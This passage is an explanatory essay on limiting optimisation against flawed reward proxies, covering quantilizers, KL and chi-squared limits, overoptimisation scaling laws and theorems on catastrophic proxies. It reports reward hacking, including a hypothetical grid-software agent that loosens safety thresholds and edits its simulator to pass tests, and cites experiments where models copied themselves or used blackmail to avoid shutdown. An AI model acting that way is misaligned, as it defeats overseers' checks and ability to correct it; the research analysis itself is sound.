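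The proof of the harm bound is short. Let p(a) be the reference probability of action a and P(a) the quantilizer's. An action entirely within the top fraction has P(a) = p(a)/q, one that straddles the edge has less, and the rest have zero. So P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Multiply both sides by any harm c(a) that is never negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's expected harm. If the couriers injure someone on one shift in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 injures someone on at most one shift in 20,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the score or the power of the optimiser, and the bound holds even if c is unknown.

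No other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The bound must hold for every possible harm, including a harm of 1 on a single action a and 0 elsewhere, so a policy can choose a with probability at most p(a)/q. A quantilizer maximises the expected score under these caps by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

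*When to use quantilization* notes that the original theorems cover cases where effects outside the score can only be harmful. But selecting for a high score can also remove benefits that the score doesn't measure. If couriers who stop to help people deliver fewer parcels, the top fifth of shifts by parcels delivered may include none in which a courier stopped to help.

### A one-in-a-million action

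A quantilizer and a KL budget can permit very different risks at the same KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy takes some harmful action with probability one in a million. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/q). When q = 1/e, or about 37%, the divergence is 1 nat and the harmful action's probability is at most about 2.7 in a million.

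Now suppose the only rule is that the divergence must not exceed 1 nat. A policy that takes the harmful action with probability x, and leaves the proportions of all other actions unchanged, has a divergence of

x log(x/0.000001) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/0.999999)

At x = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × log 95,000 = 1.089 and the second is 0.905 × log 0.905 = −0.090. They sum to 0.999, so the budget permits the harmful action about 9.5% of the time, or 95,000 times as often as the reference policy takes it. The divergence stays low because it averages the logarithm of the increase, which is only 11.5 for the harmful action and has a weight of 0.095.

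Suppose a policy takes a harmful action with probability one in a million before training. If training uses a KL penalty with weight β = 1 and all other actions score the same, the harmful action would have to score 11.6 points more than the others for its probability to reach about 10%. Limiting the range of scores could therefore prevent such an increase. If all scores lie within a range R, training with the penalty can't multiply any action's probability by more than e^(R/β). With R = β, the harmful action's probability stays at or below 2.7 in a million.

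### Heavy-tailed errors

If the score is unbounded, even a tiny KL budget can fail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an average score as high as you like while their KL divergence from the reference is as close to zero as you like. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and true quality has a light tail, those policies are no better than the reference.

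The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Those outputs contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t)/P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table gives the exact divergence for c = 10 and two made-up tails. Raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence for the policy with an exponential tail.

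| Threshold t | Outputs above t after the change | KL if P(score > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(score > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the average score rises by 15 points in the heavy-tailed case. A van like this would drive as the couriers do on all but one shift in 100,000, and on that shift it would trigger a scanner fault that logs over a million parcels. The policy is about as good as its reference, so "catastrophic" here means only that all the apparent improvement is fake.

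Quantilizers are also vulnerable to heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues studied a system that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises. In that case, a quantilizer with a very small q would multiply the permitted harm while barely improving average quality.

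If the errors are light-tailed and independent, however, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues tested whether errors were light-tailed or heavy-tailed in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores of ordinary generated text were close to a bell curve, while scores of random text were ambiguous for the larger model. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, but these models appear to have light tails.

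Earlier experiments with reward models, however, had shown quality falling under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the models' errors depend on the quality of the answer. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the very highest scores all go to mediocre answers, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

They suggest bounded rewards as one way to prevent the heavy-tailed failure. The company could cap a shift's score at 60 parcels, so that a shift with a scanner fault would score no higher than an excellent one. But a cap can misstate the goal. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

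### Limiting the states a policy visits

A limit on each action's probability can also fail to prevent slow drift. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy doses insulin using a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the action probabilities barely change, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

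Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose limiting the change in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence

χ² = E[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1]

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and reference policies and the average is over the new policy's behaviour. This averages the increase itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. The quantilizer with q = 1/e has a χ² of 1.72. A budget of that size would let the one-in-a-million action reach 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under the KL budget.

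Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6)/0.8 = 1.125. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not improve. To calculate the bound, the company needs an estimate of r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

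Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. One was a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed. The policy that maximised it blocked the slip roads, so cars already on the motorway went faster while those waiting to join never got on. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
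|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Any limit was far better than none. On glucose, limiting actions gave no improvement over the reference, while limiting occupancy recovered most of the possible gain. The results overstate how well every method would do in practice, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a real designer couldn't choose it that way. A χ² limit on states alone barely beat the reference on traffic, scoring −2.18. The occupancy measure also has no simple formula, so a separate network has to estimate the divergence, and its errors weaken the guarantee.

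The fifth environment was a chatbot that gives a single answer, so an occupancy limit and an action limit are the same thing. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81. The difference between the two limits should matter more for systems that act over many steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

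### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies.

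With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

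Larger proxy models and more labels both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result could depend on their training settings.

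Later work found similar curves in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

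Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. If K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most roughly

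σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

The K part holds because a policy close to the reference can't select very strongly among answers. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. A company should therefore set K near log(pM). That is 6.9 nats if pM is 1,000 and 13.8 nats if pM is a million, so a thousand times as much data justifies only twice the budget and raises the possible gain by 41%.

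In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But because it levels off and never falls, it shows where more optimisation stops helping but not where it starts to do damage, which a safety limit also has to allow for.

### Training, selection and prompts

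Optimising a poor proxy can quickly ruin a model, even with a KL penalty. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, but ignored whether the answer was right. The average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

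The share of the model's responses that contained an answer in the required format fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so responses were cut off before the answer, which was supposed to come last. Of the roughly 35 responses that did contain an answer, 65.7% were correct. Sahoo and Shenk haven't tested whether a higher limit would bring the answers back. They also deliberately built a bad proxy and report only one penalty strength (β = 0.02), so the experiment can't show how a stronger penalty or a reasonable proxy would have performed.

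The same problem can arise without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training with best-of-n selection and with prompt search, where software repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one production system, a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model use words the judge scored highly, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

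A short edit to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of edits doesn't limit the KL divergence. Prompts do have the advantage that people can read them.

Prompt search can raise a score without exploiting its errors. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, searched for better instructions for a 7-billion-parameter model doing simulated household tasks. The best instructions raised the model's success rate on 134 tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%, with rules such as not repeating an action that had no effect. A second search with twice the budget reached 72.4%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. The score was an exact check of whether the model had completed the task, so there was little error to exploit. When a measure is this accurate, limiting the optimiser can be much less important.

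### When to stop

It is tempting to train until the score levels off. Wahi gives a small example that shows why this fails. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 16% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.5% | 1 | 0.1 |

The proxy is accurate for the common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

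| Candidates n | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 512 | 0.994 | 0.123 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

True quality peaks at n = 8, while the proxy is still rising quickly with no visible change. By the time the proxy levels off, the system produces almost nothing but output e, and true quality is lower than it would have been with no optimisation.

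Sometimes no amount of optimisation helps. Wahi gives a second proxy that overrates output a, which the model already produces half the time. Selecting between just two candidates with this proxy lowers average quality from 0.309 to 0.179. According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that as selection gets stronger, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

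A stopping rule therefore needs a measure of quality that the optimiser doesn't train on. For the van, the company could send inspectors along on a sample of shifts. For a language model, the developer could pay experts to grade answers to questions not used in training. New questions aren't enough if the same flawed judge grades the answers, because it will repeat its mistakes, and a second judge helps only if it makes different ones.

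The independent measure also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between models. If a company saves 50 versions of a model and picks the one that scores best on a protected test, this is best-of-50 selection, and the winner may owe part of its score to the test's errors. Wahi recommends keeping a set of cases untouched until the end. These tests also have to be fairly large. With 300 graded answers and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so quality could drop by several points before anyone could be confident that it had.

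### Problems with relying on a reference policy

All of these limits depend on a safe reference policy. Suppose the couriers speed on 30% of shifts, and those are the shifts on which they deliver the most parcels. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then speed on every shift. This is still within the guarantee, because the harm rises by a factor of 3.3 and the bound allows a factor of 10. If a company uses human driving as its reference policy, it starts with human accident rates, and optimisation can multiply them.

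Many small choices can also add up to something the reference policy would almost never do. Suppose a van passes 20 junctions, couriers turn left or right with equal probability at each, and one particular sequence of turns is dangerous. Couriers would follow that sequence about once in a million trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at every junction always picks the higher-scoring turn, so it could follow the dangerous sequence on every trip. Doubling the probability of each turn multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole route keeps the risk to at most about two in a million, but the company then has to generate and score complete routes in advance, which is hard when traffic changes during the trip.

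The same compounding occurs if the company keeps retraining its reference policy on the quantilizer's own shifts. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 each time permits 100 times the original harm after two rounds and a million times after six. A limit on how far each training update can move the policy, such as the trust region in CPO, doesn't limit the total distance either.

A quantilizer also limits useful behaviour. If the couriers would try an excellent new route once in a billion shifts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes it at most once in a million. To make the route likely, q would have to be close to one in a billion, and the bound would then no longer rule out anything the couriers do once in a million shifts. A KL budget of 1 nat would let the van take the new route on about 6% of shifts, because such a budget allows large increases in the probability of rare actions, whether harmful or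 useful. The company can get some of the benefit safely by having people test the new route first and then add it to the reference policy.

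## Do more capable systems need a fixed limit on optimisation?

A fixed limit is a cap on optimisation pressure that developers set in advance and stick to no matter how good the scores look. The case for one is strongest when a system is nearly perfect at maximising a flawed objective and nobody can correct the objective later. It is much less clear how closely real systems fit that description, or where the cap should be.

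### Errors that training can't remove

Maier and colleagues begin with a common belief in machine learning, that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it fails for every realistic system. Their first step is a standard breakdown of a model's error, which compares four versions of it:

- f*, the best of all possible models
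- θ*, the best model that a network of the chosen size can represent
- θ̃, the model of that size that fits the training data best
- θ̂, the model that training actually produces

If 𝓛 is a model's loss in real use, where lower is better, then

𝓛(θ̂) − 𝓛(f*) = [𝓛(θ̂) − 𝓛(θ̃)] + [𝓛(θ̃) − 𝓛(θ*)] + [𝓛(θ*) − 𝓛(f*)]

The three brackets are the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. Suppose the van's loss is the percentage of parcels that arrive late, and the four models score 2%, 3%, 6% and 7% in the order listed. The van then does 5 percentage points worse than the best possible model. One point comes from imperfect training, three from limited training data and one from the size of the network.

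Maier and colleagues are wrong to state that none of the three errors can be negative. The optimisation error can be, because a network that fits the training data slightly less well may do better on real roads. If early stopping produced a van with 5% late parcels, its optimisation error would be −1. The van would still fall short of the best model, so their conclusion holds. The correction slightly strengthens their case, because it means that stopping early can bring a system closer to its objective.

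The estimation error matters most to their argument because it changes what the model learns to do. In their example, an image classifier learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears on another background. More data would help, but many models would still fit any finite dataset equally well and behave differently on data outside it.

The objective itself also doesn't capture what developers want. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. A reward model that learns them from human feedback has the same three kinds of error as any other model.

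Maier and colleagues then apply Goodhart's law, under which optimising a score can become harmful if extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme values of the goal. Nobody can write the goal as a formula, so nobody can work out beforehand whether extreme errors are more common. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to be optimised past a certain point.

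### Is harm the default?

Not knowing where the breaking point is doesn't justify assuming either harm or safety by default. Maier and colleagues give another reason to assume harm, which is that the error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves out. But having many directions doesn't by itself make extreme errors common. If the errors are small and independent, their sum is close to a bell curve, in which extreme values are rare.

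The experiments don't settle the question either. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true return peak and then fall in only about a fifth of cases. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, though such errors can still do harm.

A better argument for caution is based on the size of the possible harm. Suppose more training gains 1 if it goes well and loses 100, irreversibly, if it goes badly. More training is then a bad bet if the chance of it going badly exceeds about 1%. This argument applies even if harm isn't the default outcome, but somebody has to estimate the chance and the loss.

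Maier and colleagues think that if developers can't predict the breaking point and only notice it when they reach it, it could be too late to correct the system. A capable system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and gains resources, so they expect strong optimisation to favour systems that resist correction. They cite experiments in which language models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. This part of the argument depends on systems developing goals like staying on and gaining resources, which some philosophers dispute. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour in those experiments was role-play.

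### A proof about capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove when a capable agent becomes dangerous. In their model, a designer's true reward depends only on the outcome and lies between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward function, which also depends only on the outcome. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

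A catastrophe is defined here by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy, such as an untrained network controlling a robot, contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. V₀ is the best average true reward that such a policy can earn.

An uninformed reward contains no such information either, but a capable agent still maximises it. The agent might rearrange the world to suit an untrained reward model, in ways people would probably hate. The best average true reward from doing this is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. Marklund and colleagues set a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call any performance below it catastrophic.

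*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, gives a definition that is easier to apply. It compares the baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, with the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a series of random states. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.99, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An agent that scores 30 has undone 70% of the benefits that people had before it was deployed.

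The main theorem in the first paper gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward. If the agent performs at V† or better, then

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here KL compares two weighted coins that land heads with those probabilities, and p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

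Suppose a planning system can reorganise a city's deliveries, and one in 1,000 possible arrangements is acceptable. The arrangements fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be achievable, depending on conditions the designer can't predict. So p is 1/1,000. A random plan changes very little and has an acceptable result 95% of the time, so V₀ = 0.95.

The system chooses the arrangement with the highest proxy reward in the achievable group. If the proxy contains no information, that choice is acceptable one time in 1,000, which is far worse than a random plan. To make it acceptable 90% of the time, the designer must give the top reward to an acceptable arrangement in about 90% of the groups, because any of them could be the achievable one. For each group, this takes at least

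0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.999) = 8.5 bits

so 1,000 groups take at least 8,500 bits. (This simple case doesn't need the σ̄ term.) With a million groups, the minimum is 8.5 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their experiments on over-optimisation.

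### How realistic are the assumptions?

Marklund and colleagues believe that real systems would need far more information than this. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so the software still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The power company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it couldn't list every trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

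That estimate could be much too high, because the theorem depends on how much information it takes to pick out any acceptable outcome. Unless acceptable outcomes are extremely rare, this is far less information than a full description requires.

The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other, but a designer who objects to one blackout probably objects to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with identical rewards, and argue that the required information would still be enormous. This argument assumes that either every outcome in a cluster is achievable or none is. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. At least one of them is then achievable 63% of the time, and the minimum information required falls from 8.5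 million bits to about 13. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe proxy, though writing one may still be difficult.

A proxy can also fail badly in a much more orderly world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for an intermediate stage on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the agent then needs about 100 steps before it can earn anything else, so it averages 10 points per step. If the designer adds just 50 points, a twentieth of the reward for success, for every step spent at a useful intermediate stage, the agent earns more by staying there and never reaches the goal.

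The theorem's assumption of near-perfect optimisation is in tension with Maier and colleagues' claim that training never fully achieves its objective. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open when a frozen system would behave as though it were. The theorem also doesn't apply when developers reward actions instead of outcomes, as they do when they train a system to imitate people.

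### Leaving something out of the objective

An older paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), models a world with several valuable features and limited resources, in which the proxy includes only some of the features. It doesn't treat rewards as random. In its example of a recommendation system, people care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the four features' squares at or below 100.

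Suppose the features start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy is ad revenue plus engagement quality, the system ends with those two features at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

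They also give a condition for unlimited harm. For each level of true utility, there is a set of states that resources allow and that are at least that good. If every such set is closed and bounded, true utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that the minimum of some missing feature is low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough. If the four features had started at 3 each, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1, so the flawed proxy would have left people better off. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

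Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the example that started at 18, the best possible total with no diversity is 17.3, so the condition holds and optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse. It doesn't hold in the example that started at 12. This test is more useful to a designer, who can ask whether any gain in the score would make up for losing an omitted feature altogether. But it describes only where optimisation ends up, and a real system might stop long before that.

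### Correcting the objective

All these results assume that the proxy stays the same, but developers can change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy can work in principle. At each stage, the designer builds a proxy from the feature that would add the most utility for the resources it uses and the feature that would add the least, and holds the others constant. With the features at 2, 4, 6 and 6, the system would first give up some diversity or well-being to raise ad revenue. Repeating this brings each feature to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

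He also considers a less demanding approach, in which people stop the system when things get worse and then write a better proxy. People need only judge whether life is improving, though even that may be hard if the harm is delayed or has another cause. The system also has to let people switch it off.

An agent that is uncertain about its objective may have a reason to let people intervene. This idea is associated with the off-switch game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose the van's planning software assigns a new route a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Taking the route is worth 2 on average. If the software first asks a dispatcher who knows the answer, it will take the route only when the route is good, which is worth 6 on average. The software therefore does better by asking, even without an instruction to be cautious.

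This caution disappears as the software's confidence increases. If it assigns a 99% probability to the route being good, taking the route has an expected value of 9.8, while asking a dispatcher who is wrong 5% of the time has an expected value of 9.4. The software therefore takes the route without asking, whether or not the 99% estimate is accurate.

Being uncertain about the true reward isn't enough to exempt an agent from Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Their proof covers an agent that works out the best estimate of the true reward from the proxy, and the same minimum applies. To fall outside the theorem, an agent has to keep gaining information after it starts work. They suggest that it could receive feedback on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn from its surroundings what people want. They haven't proved that any of this prevents catastrophe, and they leave the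 question for future research.

### Setting the limit and paying for it

Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right amount of optimisation can be better than none. They use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the best uninformed policies. As long as some of those policies may be better than others in the true environment, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent earns more than V₀, however little information the proxy contains. The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. With such a proxy, the first small increase in optimisation pressure always helps on average, because it favours the better policies.

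That doesn't tell a developer whether their own proxy is of this kind, how much they could gain or how strong the penalty should be. Suppose a system chooses between ordinary, good and disastrous plans, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The reference policy picks ordinary and good plans about equally often and a disastrous one once in a million times, so its average true reward is 0.95. A KL penalty with weight β = 0.2 raises the average to 0.999. With β = 0.1, the average is 0.958, still slightly above the reference policy's. But if the reference policy picked a disastrous plan once in 10,000 times, the average at β = 0.1 would be only 0.185. A developer who had tested the reference policy a thousand times would probably have seen no disastrous plans in either case, and so couldn't tell whether β = 0.1 was safe.

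A limit that suits today's systems may also fail for more capable ones. *Robustness to Scale*, a 2018 forum post, recommends asking whether a safety proposal would still work if the system became much more capable. Such a system might get around a restriction, or learn to produce plans that exploit weaknesses in the program that checks them. The post accepts that developers may have to rely on less robust systems and avoid pushing them too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best KL divergence hardly changed with the size of the language model. This is encouraging for KL limits, but those models were far less capable than the systems that worry Marklund and colleagues.

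Whether to limit the optimiser or improve the objective depends partly on how well developers can find the right place to stop. In the recommendation example, the total started at 18, and the system could first use spare resources to raise ad revenue from 2 to 3.46, bringing the total to 19.46. A perfect objective would add only 0.54 if the company stopped the system there, but 5.9 if the company let it run to the end, where the total is 14.1. A company that can't tell where to stop therefore has much more reason to pay for better measurements.

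The company would also bear much of the cost of stopping, because its ad revenue would be 3.46 instead of 7.07, while the benefits of diversity and community well-being would go mostly to other people. A company that kept to the limit could lose business to a rival that didn't, so it would have good reason to want the limit to apply to everyone. People outside the industry would also lose some benefits. Rewarding outcomes is attractive partly because a system might find a cure for cancer that no researcher knows how to look for, and if a limit prevented that, patients would go without the cure.

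## Which layer of a system should a safety constraint govern?

Suppose the delivery company switches to electric vans and installs 100 chargers at its depot. Each charger has a limit of 50 kW, and the depot's supply can deliver 3 MW. These limits don't protect the supply, because 100 chargers running at 50 kW draw 5 MW and overload it. A limit on the total draw doesn't protect the chargers either. If 99 chargers draw 20 kW each and a faulty one draws 80 kW, the total is only 2.06 MW, but the faulty charger is overheating its cable.

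The company could protect the supply by lowering every charger's limit to 30 kW, but this would slow charging even when there is spare power. With only 20 vans plugged in, they would draw 0.6 MW of the available 3 MW, and a van that needs 100 kWh would take 3 hours 20 minutes to charge instead of 2 hours. It is usually better to have both limits and to assign each one to the part of the system that can measure the relevant quantity and act in time.

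### Planners, skills and actuators

Engineers often divide a controller into layers that make decisions at different speeds. In the van, a planner picks subgoals, such as reaching the next junction. A skill, such as changing lane, turns the current subgoal into steering and braking commands. Actuators, the motors that steer the wheels and press the brakes, carry out those commands. The intervals in the table are made up but realistic.

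| Layer | Time between decisions | A constraint it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 seconds | Stay out of the school's street at half past three |
| Skill | 0.5 seconds | Change lane only if the gap behind is at least 20 m |
| Actuators | 0.01 seconds | Don't accelerate with a person within stopping distance |

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains one policy to choose subgoals or skills and another to carry them out. A single choice by the upper policy can last many steps, and its estimated value has to reflect that. If a skill z takes k steps, earns a discounted reward R and leaves the van in state s′, its value is

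Q(s, z) = E[R + γ^k V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. With γ = 0.9, a skill that takes five steps, earns 3 points and ends in a state worth 10 has a value of 3 + 0.59 × 10 = 8.9. The upper policy makes far fewer decisions than a single policy would, which makes long tasks easier to learn.

### The case for low layers

Low-level quantities are easier to measure. The van has sensors for speed, distance and brake pressure, but none for how much it disrupts a neighbourhood.

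Lower layers also respond sooner. A van at 15 m/s travels 150 m between two decisions by its planner, so the planner can't react in time to a child who steps off the kerb. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that organisations and machines commonly handle such delays by giving responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner.

Proofs are also easier at this level. A barrier function for braking needs only the distance, the speed and the maximum braking force, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for a whole delivery route.

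### The case for high layers

A plan can be harmful even if every command in it is harmless. Forty vans could each drive past a hospital at walking pace, stop for every pedestrian and together block the ambulances. Leveson gives a similar example from air traffic, where each aircraft takes the best path to a busy airport and they all arrive at once. In her view, safety is a property of a whole system and never of one part. An engineer can test a valve's reliability in isolation, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

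Low layers also act late. A filter on the brakes can prevent a collision with a cyclist, but by then the van is already in a narrow street full of cyclists. If the filter fails once in 100,000 interventions, it will fail about once in 2,000 trips on a route that requires 50 interventions per trip. If the planner picks a route that requires only one, the filter will fail about once in 100,000 trips.

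### Banning one action at a time

Another argument for high-level constraints is that an optimiser barred from one action will take the most similar action that is still allowed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from the AI alignment wiki Arbital, predicts that designers who ban bad behaviours one by one will have to keep adding bans as the system finds new options.

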